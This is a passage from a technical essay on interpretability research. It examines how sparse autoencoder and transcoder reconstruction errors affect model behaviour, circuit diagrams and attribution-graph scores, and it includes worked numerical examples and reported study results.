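An example with single numbers instead of vectors shows why. Suppose the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ has variance 3, the error $\varepsilon$ has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The activation $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$ then has variance 4, and the best linear prediction of the error is $x/4$, with an $R^2$ of 25%. The activation predicts the error only because it contains the error. With vectors, if the reconstruction and the error occupy different entries, the activation predicts the error perfectly, even when the features carry no information about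 it.

The same case explains the suspicious 50%. The nonlinear error is $\varepsilon - x/4 = (3\varepsilon - \hat{x})/4$, which contains the reconstruction with a minus sign. The reconstruction therefore predicts 25% of the variance in the nonlinear error, although it is uncorrelated with the error as a whole. A similar effect must occur in a real SAE, because subtracting a linear function of $x$ from $x - \hat{x}$ always leaves the $-\hat{x}$ term.

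A reconstruction being shorter than the activation also doesn't show that the error is correlated with the reconstruction. In the first worked example, the reconstruction $(5, 6, 8)$ was about 9% shorter than the activation $(5, 10, 5)$, even though the error was at right angles to the reconstruction. If such an error made up 19% of the activation's squared length, we would expect the reconstruction to be about 10% shorter than the activation.

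Correlation between the error and the features matters for attributions, which measure how much each feature contributes to a later quantity. Suppose a later quantity equals $2a + 3b$, where $a$ is the strength of a feature and $b$ is the size of the error in some direction, both with variance 1. If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, the right attribution for a unit of the feature is 2, whatever the error contains. This attribution is merely incomplete, because the feature accounts for 4 of the total variance of 13.

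If the correlation is 0.5, a researcher who regresses the later quantity on the feature gets 3.5, as in the path model. A researcher who can read the weight directly from the network still gets 2, which is the effect of increasing the feature alone. But on real text the feature and the error tend to rise together, so if the error contains another part of the same concept, an attribution of 2 understates how much the concept matters.

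Reading off weights doesn't fully avoid the problem, because training fits the feature directions to data. A dictionary with too few features may merge correlated ones into a single direction, which Shi and colleagues call hedging. The merged direction then includes some of the missing feature's effect, which is another form of omitted-variable bias.

Engels and colleagues mostly test whether the error can be predicted from the activation. Their results show that the error has structure, and probably that SAEs consistently miss certain directions, but not that the error is correlated with the features the SAE kept. Their closest test of such a correlation uses features at earlier components to predict the error at layer 20. Those features explain some of the error's variance, but no more than about 10%.

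Even a correlation of zero between reconstruction error and the features would not be very reassuring. For given feature strengths, the directions that minimise squared error leave an error uncorrelated with every feature, as in any least-squares fit. Training only approximates this, but to the extent that it does, reconstruction error is more like a regression residual than a disturbance, and a residual can be uncorrelated with every predictor even when a coefficient is badly wrong.

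### What the error might consist of

Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three components:

$$\varepsilon = \sum_{i > m} w_i\,y_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

The sum covers the sparse features that an SAE with $m$ features hasn't learned, where $y_i$ is a feature's direction and $w_i$ is its strength. The dense term is anything in the activation that a few directions can't capture. The introduced term is error that the SAE itself adds, for example by giving a feature slightly the wrong direction or strength. The formula resembles Kenny's list of omitted causes, except that it has no term for true randomness, since the network has none.

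They tested whether their method could tell dense structure from introduced error by using the SAE's reconstructions, whose features they knew, in place of real activations. They added noise either to these inputs, to imitate dense structure, or to the SAE's outputs, to imitate introduced error. The estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the matching kind of noise, and 0.14 or less with the other kind. The test failed on activations built from random vectors, however, so the split relies on real activations resembling the SAE's reconstructions.

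Unlearned features are the best-supported explanation for much of the linear error. They would explain why it shrinks as dictionaries grow and why the error's squared length is so predictable. Suppose two unlearned features lie along perpendicular unit vectors $y_1$ and $y_2$, and each is either off or on, with strengths 2 and 3 when on. The dot product of the error with $2y_1 + 3y_2$ is 4 when only the first is on, 9 when only the second is on, and 13 when both are, which equals the error's squared length each time.

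Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The SAE trained on the linear part left an FVU of 0.54, against 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and its features were about five percentage points easier for a language model to interpret. Both gaps are modest. The nonlinear part isn't harmless, since it raises the model's loss about as much as its size would suggest.

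*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs on the same Gemma model. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error on clinical text, and less of that error was linearly predictable. One would expect this if the general-purpose SAEs had no room left for the finer medical features.

Earlier work also suggested dense structure. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that reconstruction error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow, and proposed that activations contain an unstructured component. Shi and colleagues recount that SAEs trained on random Gaussian data barely improved as they got wider, which makes such a component a plausible source of the plateau. Engels's MIT thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), likewise suggests that SAEs systematically miss certain subspaces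 because the features there are inherently dense.

There is good evidence that dense features exist. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features active on more than a tenth of all tokens. They removed the directions of these features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained, and it learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE did learn dense ones. Some dense features track how far into a sentence or paragraph the model is, which is relevant to nearly every token. But SAEs did learn these features, so the experiment shows that the model contains dense structure, but not that the error does.

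Some features may need more than one dimension. Shi and colleagues cite work finding the days of the week arranged in a circle inside GPT-2 small. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a toy circle and found that the training loss kept falling as more features divided it into shorter arcs. A circle that appears often could therefore take up SAE features that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million features captured only 3 million distinct ones.

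If that happened in real models, SAEs would fail to learn other features because of the curved ones, and wider dictionaries would help much less than hoped. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether it does. When they let the points vary in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs stopped dividing up the shape.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report on preliminary results from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, considers a further possibility: a model may build up a feature over several layers, and SAEs trained on single layers may miss the partly built versions. The report presents this idea as speculative, and the SAE-like networks trained across layers to look for such features had too many dead units to be useful. Shi and colleagues add that spreading a feature over several layers does not by itself guarantee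 an error at any one of them.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the usual kind of encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, can't always find the best sparse description even where one exists. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes this to replacing a separate search for each activation with one quick pass. But when Engels and colleagues searched separately for each activation, using gradient pursuit, they recovered only a few per cent of the error and almost none of the nonlinear part. Unless gradient pursuit is a poor search method, most of the error at layer 20 comes from the dictionary or from the limit on how many features can be active at once.

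## How much of a model's behaviour depends on the reconstruction error?

The reconstruction error can have plenty of structure and still not affect what the model does. Researchers test whether it does by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and measuring how much the model's predictions change. This removes the error and leaves the features unchanged, so any change in the predictions comes from losing the error.

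The effect of the reconstruction error on behaviour depends on which parts of the activation the later layers use. In the first worked example, the activation was $(5, 10, 5)$ and the reconstruction was $(5, 6, 8)$. A later neuron that uses only the first entry gets 5 in both cases. A neuron that fires when the third entry is above 6 doesn't fire in the original run, but does fire when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

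### SAE errors against random noise

In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size, using 2 million tokens and SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. For each activation, Gurnee picked a random point as far from it as the SAE's reconstruction was, then replaced the activation with each of the two in turn. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

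The gap did not come from reconstructions being too short. It also did not come from errors at neighbouring tokens reinforcing one another, because it remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token. The size of the gap varied widely. Compared with 500 random points for the same token, some reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, and others did far more. Gurnee called the errors pathological and took them as a sign that SAEs make systematic mistakes and may miss important parts of what the model represents.

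One commenter suggested nearly the opposite reading. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, the features constantly interfere with each other slightly, so later layers need some way to filter out small readings. This makes random noise unusually harmless. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries, so a random error of length 10 has a component of only about $10/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.36$ along any given direction. If later layers filter out readings below 1, the error will hardly affect them. An error of the same length spread evenly over four perpendicular feature directions has a component of 5 along each, which is large enough to affect them.

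On this account, an SAE that found the right directions but got their strengths slightly wrong would do more damage than random noise, so Gurnee's result would be weak evidence in favour of SAEs. The commenter was very unsure about this. Gurnee replied that the explanation was probably more complicated, since this account implies that reconstructions should always be much worse than random points, and many weren't. Other commenters questioned the comparison because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and random noise doesn't reflect this.

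Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this last suspicion. They reran Gurnee's comparison and found the same gap, then added a more realistic kind of noise. They took the difference between two unrelated activations and moved the original activation in that direction, by the same distance as before. With this noise, the gap largely closed. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the realistic noise did nearly the same damage, but the match was much worse at some other layers.

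The idea that later layers filter out noise has some independent support. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that real activations sit on plateaus, where a small change in any direction barely affects the output. Artificial activations assembled from SAE features had no such plateaus, so real activations seem to have some property that a plausible sum of features lacks.

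I therefore think "pathological" was too strong, but the better baseline doesn't make the errors harmless, because deleting them still changes the predictions by the same amount. Lee and Heimersheim showed that other realistic changes the same size as the errors are about as harmful.

### Deleting the error from a grammar circuit

An average over all kinds of text doesn't show which behaviours are affected. The AI Safety Camp team, which suspected that errors hold partly built features, looked closely at one behaviour, subject-verb agreement. Given "The girls that the assistants hate", Gemma 2 2B has to continue with a plural verb such as "go", which agrees with "girls". An earlier group had mapped a circuit for this task that included both SAE features and error nodes, and some of the error nodes appeared to matter a lot.

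The team measured the model's margin $m$, which is its score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one, and rescaled it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m_{\text{full}}$ is the intact model's margin and $m_{\text{none}}$ is the margin when every node takes its average value. A score of 1 means that nothing has been lost.

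Replacing the residual stream errors at the last word with their averages, in every layer except the final two, reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Errors in the attention and MLP outputs mattered much less.

Next they left those errors out but set some later features to their values from the intact run. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85. The team had hoped to restore just a single "plural subject" feature, but that was not enough. Much of the error's influence therefore seems to pass through features that SAEs capture a few layers later. In a path model, this would be an omitted cause that acts mainly through a measured variable. A diagram that starts at layer 18 could look nearly complete without showing where its features came from.

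No single layer's error was decisive. Deleting the errors of a few neighbouring layers did little harm in the first ten layers, but deleting the errors of all eight layers from 11 to 18 cut faithfulness to about 0.3. Models can often compensate for a missing part, so small deletions may understate how much the model normally relies on the error.

Deleting the reconstruction error can also overstate how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Later layers did not receive reconstructions without the error during training, so they may fail because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of what information it has lost. Delisle and Tan found a related effect with features. Some features in their SAEs have unwanted components that cancel one another out, and deleting one of these features breaks the cancellation. In four models, removing only a feature's component outside the dominant direction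 reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from deleting the whole feature.

A reader of the AI Safety Camp report objected that the error might only keep the activation looking normal. The reader suggested restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, since the objection would be more plausible if only the nonlinear part mattered. The team answered that the error also carries information about the particular sentence. When they took the error from a sentence with a singular subject and put it into one with a plural subject, the model moved towards the singular verb. Keeping the activation normal wouldn't explain that shift, and the reader agreed that the result made the objection much weaker. The proposed test would still be worth running, since both explanations could be partly right.

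The team's probing experiments gave a less clear answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a fact from an activation. The team trained probes on statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Azerbaijan" to detect whether the statement was true, who was speaking, and combinations of the two. At first, probes trained on the error outperformed those trained on the reconstruction and even those trained on the full activation. With a better training method, all the probes improved and those trained on the full activation did best, so the early result was probably an artefact of the original method. Probes can read information from the error, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

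A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a faithfulness score of 0.83 over all 50,538 sentences, but only 0.53 on the 16,433 where the model clearly preferred the correct verb. On many of the others, $m_{\text{full}}$ and $m_{\text{none}}$ were nearly equal, so their difference, which is the score's denominator, was close to zero. If $m_{\text{full}}$ were 0.6 and $m_{\text{none}}$ were 0.5, for instance, a circuit with a margin of 1.5 would score 10.

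### What a rise in loss is worth

A similar ratio makes SAEs look better than they are on ordinary text. A language model's loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. Many papers report the effect of inserting an SAE as "loss recovered":

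$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The baseline is the loss after removing the activation entirely, usually by setting it to zero. This damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. One participant in the discussion of this measure guessed that the zero-baseline loss was 13 nats, which is worse than the 10.8 nats from assigning equal probability to every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary.

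The interpretability researcher Bushnaq argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a better measure is the amount of training compute needed to produce an equally good model. Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training compute.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, no amount of training could bring it below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the distance to that floor. (This is roughly the shape of the Chinchilla scaling curves, which Bushnaq used.) The model is 0.3 above the floor, so a model with a tenth of the compute would be 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 above it, with a loss of 2.13. If inserting an SAE raises the loss to 2.13, the effect is equivalent to removing nine-tenths of the training compute. With a zero-ablation baseline of 13, loss recovered is (13 − 2.13) / (13 − 2) = 98.8%.

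Replacing the activation with its average does less damage than setting it to zero, so it is a stricter baseline. The last column below uses this baseline, with an assumed loss of 7.

| Loss with the SAE | Compute for an equally good model | Loss recovered (baseline 13) | Loss recovered (baseline 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13 | 1/10 | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| 2.31 | 1/100 | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| 2.57 | 1/1,000 | 94.8% | 88.5% |

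Even the stricter baseline gives a respectable 88.5% to an SAE that has undone 99.9% of the training compute.

The best real result Bushnaq knew of was for an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, where using the SAE's reconstruction reduced performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* gives the same figure. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs fell between a hundredth and a tenth, or lower. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and a circuit analysis usually needs several SAEs.

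More recent SAEs still leave a noticeable gap. Delisle and Tan inserted SAEs with 64 active features at the middle layer of several open models:

| Model | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.081 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.089 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.089 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.115 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.238 |

The SAEs were fairly small, with only four times as many features as the activation has entries, so better scores are possible. Training on activations without the dominant direction, and adding that direction back afterwards, reduced the damage by up to 44%.

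This table can't be used to rank the models, because the same rise in loss matters more when the starting loss is low. On the curve above, a rise of 0.09 from a loss of 2.0 undoes about a fivefold increase in compute, while the same rise from 3.3 undoes less than a 1.5-fold increase. The same problem arose in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compared checkpoints of a model during training. Inserting reconstructions raised the loss less in barely trained checkpoints than in well-trained ones, because the barely trained ones already had a high loss.

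Converting loss into compute requires a family of smaller models with a known scaling curve, which researchers often don't have. The result also depends on which part of the model the SAE replaces. One reply to Bushnaq accepted that the loss of performance was real and easy to overlook, but proposed judging SAEs by how useful they are for particular tasks.

Whether that is good enough depends on what one wants to explain. A researcher who only wants to detect lies or steer a model may not need an SAE that preserves performance on all text. The counterargument is that a model probably handles many tasks with the same general machinery. If the features work only on a narrow set of prompts, they may not be the variables the machinery uses, and an explanation built on them may fail on the next prompt. In the extreme case of a single token, one could call the whole activation a "feature" and get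 a perfect reconstruction. The reply was that large models may really be collections of narrow tricks, in which case narrow explanations would be the right kind, but neither side had much evidence.

Researchers can also reduce the gap with further training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a short final round of training on both KL divergence and reconstruction error significantly reduces the rise in loss. McDougall and colleagues did this for some of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to suit the SAE, but the model being explained is then no longer quite the original.

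A method with a lower loss under one test may not have a lower loss under another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a small model's weights into simple parts and compares the result with transcoders. When the evaluation differed from the training set-up, its method held up better than end-to-end training, which optimises the model's final output.

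### Large but idle, small but consequential

The size of an error and its effect can come apart in both directions. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve GPT-2's predictions, and noted that these generally have large reconstruction errors but low KL divergence. Moving an activation along the error direction changed the predictions little until the distance reached about 50, when two unrelated activations at that layer are on average about 82 apart. Much of that error is idle. (Similarly, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that pruned neurons with a small correction fit activations worse than transcoders but preserved predictions better.)

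In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the smaller reconstruction error came with the larger increase in loss. The SAE for GPT-2 left 0.4% of the variance unexplained and raised the loss by 0.081, while the one for Qwen left only 0.04% unexplained and raised the loss by 0.115. The models differ in other ways, but the error in Qwen clearly affects the model's behaviour.

In the grammar task, an error of length 5 in a direction that no later layer uses has no effect on the verb. An error of length 0.5 along the direction that marks the subject as plural could turn "go" into "goes", even though it adds a hundredth as much to the FVU.

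## How do circuit diagrams record what they cannot explain?

The grammar circuit that the AI Safety Camp team took apart came from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). That paper's method and the attribution graph of Ameisen and colleagues are the two main ways to draw a circuit from sparse features. Both keep the reconstruction error in the diagram but connect it to the other nodes differently.

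### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues start from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure the model's behaviour with a number $m$, in this case the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". At each token, they split the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream into SAE features plus an error. This leaves the model's computation unchanged but lets a researcher change one feature or error at a time.

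The importance of a node $a$ is its indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" means the researcher runs the first prompt but sets $a$ to the value it had on the second. The notation and the idea come from Pearl. Rerunning the model for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect by multiplying the change in $a$ by the gradient of $m$, which is how fast $m$ changes with each entry of $a$. This underestimates the effects of some early layers, so they average the gradient over ten steps between the two values. They then keep the nodes and arrows whose effects exceed a threshold.

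Each error gets a single effect, as each feature does, even though an error is a vector and a feature is one number. Suppose the error changes by $(0, -3, 4)$ between the two prompts and the gradient is $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$. The estimated effect is −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the diagram would leave out this error, but it would keep two features with effects of −1.5 and 1.2.

The diagrams show features as rectangles and errors as triangles. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have", the diagram for Pythia-70M, a very small open model, has 86 nodes, and the one for Gemma 2 2B has 223. Both have a faithfulness of only 0.21, because Marks and colleagues wanted diagrams small enough to label by hand. They couldn't interpret the triangles directly, so they labeled each one by its position or by the features grouped with it.

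Circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma recover most of the behaviour. But some of those nodes are errors, and removing the residual stream errors sharply lowers the best score a circuit can reach.

In this design, an arrow can end at an error. The method estimates how much an earlier node changes the error and how much that change affects the verb. A path can therefore run from a feature for plural nouns, through an error triangle, to "have". The diagram shows that the triangle passes something on, but not what. In a path model, such a triangle would be an unmeasured step between a cause and its effect rather than a disturbance.

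### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains one next token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model and record its attention patterns, MLP outputs and normalisation denominators (the numbers the model divides vectors by to keep their size in a standard range). They then build a local replacement model for that prompt. In this model, each MLP layer's output is the transcoder's prediction plus the recorded error for that layer and token, while the attention patterns and denominators stay at their recorded values.

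Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside replication, contrasts the local replacement model with the full one, which uses the transcoder's predictions without correcting them. The full model matched the original model's next token on half of the test prompts, while the local model matches it every time.

With so much held fixed, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold each feature must cross to become active. A feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each arrow shows one of them. An earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by the weight of its link to the target, as in the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues. An error's contribution depends on the direction the target reads. For example, an error of $(0, 4, -3)$ adds 4 to the input of a feature that reads only the second entry, but nothing to the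 input of one that reads along $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$.

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors, and the most likely outputs. Each output node stands for a logit, the score the model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.

No arrows enter an error node, because the local replacement model doesn't compute the errors. It takes them from the recording, so they are constants on this prompt. The arrows would also be hard to draw. Earlier nodes reach a feature through fixed weights, but no fixed set of weights describes an error, which is the difference between the original MLP layer's output and the transcoder's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". A researcher tracing an answer backwards can go from a feature to the nodes that activated it, but has to stop at an error.

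### Error nodes and residual arrows

Wright's residue also had an arrow leaving it and none entering it. But a missing arrow means something different in the two kinds of diagram. In a path diagram, it is an assumption. Here, the assumption is that whatever was left out is unrelated to the included causes.

An error node in an attribution graph has no incoming arrows only because the tracing stops there. Errors still depend on the prompt, as features do, and an error at one layer can affect the error at the next. Attribution graphs have no arcs to show these connections.

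A path coefficient describes a population, while an error node holds the exact error for one token in one prompt. The same layer will have a different error on the next prompt, so finding out what one error node contains does not necessarily reveal anything about the others.

### Scoring a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and how much from errors. For both, they first make the arrow weights positive and rescale them so that the weights into each node add up to 1.

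The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt's tokens only through features. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

Consider a graph with one token, one feature $F$ and one logit. The logit gets 0.6 of its input from $F$ and 0.4 from an error node. $F$ gets 0.7 of its input from the token and 0.3 from another error node. The influence on the logit then divides up as follows:

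| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token → $F$ → logit | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| First error → $F$ → logit | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Second error → logit | 0.40 |

The replacement score is 0.42. The calculation is Wright's path rule, which Ameisen and colleagues apply to all paths at once. If the matrix $A$ holds the rescaled arrows, $A^2$ holds the paths of two steps, $A^3$ those of three, and so on, and the total is

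$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the small graph, $A^2$ contains the 0.42 and the 0.18, and all higher powers are zero.

For completeness, the logit has a weight of 1 and gets 0.6 of its input from non-error nodes. $F$ has a weight of 0.6, its influence on the logit, and gets 0.7 of its input from the token:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.6} = \frac{1.02}{1.6} \approx 0.64$$

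The replacement score of 0.42 means that a researcher can trace 42% of the logit to the token. The token is ultimately responsible for all of the logit, because the original model also computed both errors from the prompt, and this prompt has only one token.

Taking the absolute values of the weights can also hide how much an error matters. If features contribute +5 and −4 to a logit and an error contributes +1, the error is one tenth of the absolute total but half of the net contribution of 2.

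Long chains lower the replacement score but not completeness. If every node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is, while the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four. Real graphs show much the same pattern. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They compare cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones that write to a single layer:

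| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length (another prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. Most of the cross-layer version's advantage therefore probably comes from its shorter paths.

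Shorter paths are easier to read, but the model may not use them. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph couldn't show. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer design is less faithful here, even though it generally scores higher.

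(Marks and colleagues use "completeness" for something else. They remove the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives, so the ideal score is 0. Removing just a few nodes was enough to destroy the behaviour, even with every SAE error left in place, so the errors could not produce it on their own.)

### Omissions without an error node

A graph could score perfectly on both measures and still miss the main part of the computation, as in the "Aunt Sally" example, because both measures treat the attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which fixed attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

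The omission can also make part of a prompt look irrelevant. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and in the graph the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to. Their follow-up experiments would not reveal this, because the experiments also hold attention fixed.

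The graph also omits inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what turned those features off, but the graph doesn't show this. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing that question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

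How much a graph leaves unexplained also depends on the unit it describes. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) built graphs for long conversations from features of the average activation over a whole turn. Their SAE had a normalised error of 0.097 on these averages but 1.80 on the activations of individual tokens, which is worse than guessing zero every time. The low error on averages therefore doesn't show that the SAE captures details that vary from token to token.

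In a path model, these omissions would be variables missing from the diagram altogether, with no residual arrow to stand in for them.

### When errors take over

Sometimes error nodes make up nearly the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. The features behind the refusal were visible at the start of the reply, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated them. The transcoder's poor performance isn't surprising, since the prompt was unlike ordinary text.

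*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Haiku, estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Its examples come from that quarter, and it adds that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is well known for its finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts the line. The paper reports features for the planned word in about half of the poems investigated. In the others, either Haiku didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word Haiku planned, and the paper could not determine which.

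### What an exact match is worth

The local replacement model reproduces every output of the original model on its prompt, but it would do so with any transcoder, however bad, because it adds the transcoder's error back in. Suppose a layer computes $x^2$ and the transcoder approximates it as $2x$. At $x = 3$, the layer gives 9 and the approximation gives 6, so the recorded error is 3, and adding it back gives 9. An approximation that always gave 0 would also match, with a recorded error of 9.

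The match ensures that the contributions add up to what the model computed on that prompt, but it gives no evidence about what would happen if anything changed. If $x$ rises to 4, the layer gives 16, but the approximation plus the recorded error gives 8 + 3 = 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

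They measured the drift by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the gap grew considerably over further layers. Errors in the size of the effects grew much faster than errors in their direction, possibly because of the frozen denominators.

In a second test, on 20 prompts, the researchers removed features from the original model one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. This is encouraging, but direct links between features are almost certain to pass such a test when attention is fixed. The more important test is whether the effects pass through later features to the output as the graph predicts.

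### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so nobody reads one whole. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. For "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", the results were:

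| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input is unexplained. Pruning accounts for at least 17 percentage points of that, since the graph with 236 nodes leaves only 13% unexplained. The unexplained total includes both pruned features and reconstruction errors, although a researcher could go back and read the pruned features.

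Published diagrams usually simplify further by grouping similar features and leaving out uninteresting ones. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these simplified diagrams, because they often omit necessary parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about maths. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does score such diagrams, using versions of both scores that count only the grouped features as explained.

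### Checking a graph against the final output

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have reimplemented attribution graphs since 2025. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended the method to FLUX.1, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in several steps. Each graph explains the strength of one feature's input at one step. The local replacement model again matches the original exactly. Before pruning, the contributions and a constant, which collects terms such as biases, add up to the feature's input.

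Mazur and colleagues use one kind of node for the transcoder's reconstruction errors and another for contributions from features they didn't have enough compute to trace. They don't prune the reconstruction errors. On average, pruning widened the gap between the sum of a node's incoming arrows and its actual input by about 4 percentage points. This figure isn't comparable with the drop in completeness above, because positive and negative contributions can cancel in the sum.

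To test the graphs, the researchers strengthened or suppressed features while the model generated an image. A transcoder computed the layer that contained the feature, and the rest of the model ran normally, including 41 later blocks that the graphs don't cover. In ten experiments, people compared images made with and without the change, not knowing which was which. Where three people judged the same images, they agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.71 to 0.80.

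One experiment compared ways to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they tended to be active with the target.

This is better evidence than an exact match, because the graph could have pointed to features that had no effect on the picture. The search was exploratory. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built 150 graphs, but they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. The experiments support the causes identified in the graphs, but they did not change the error nodes, so they don't show how much of each picture depended on those nodes.

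## What passes through a linear bypass?

A circuit diagram gives each reconstruction error a node, so a reader can at least see where the features fell short. A linear bypass has no node, and FVU counts whatever it carries as explained. With the error written out, a skip transcoder divides an MLP layer's output like this:

$$y = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon$$

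Only $W_{\text{dec}}f$ comes from labelled features. The bypass, $W_{\text{skip}}x$, is the layer's whole input multiplied by one dense matrix. In Pythia-160M, a small open model whose activations have 768 entries, that matrix contains 589,824 unlabelled numbers.

### Why add a dense matrix?

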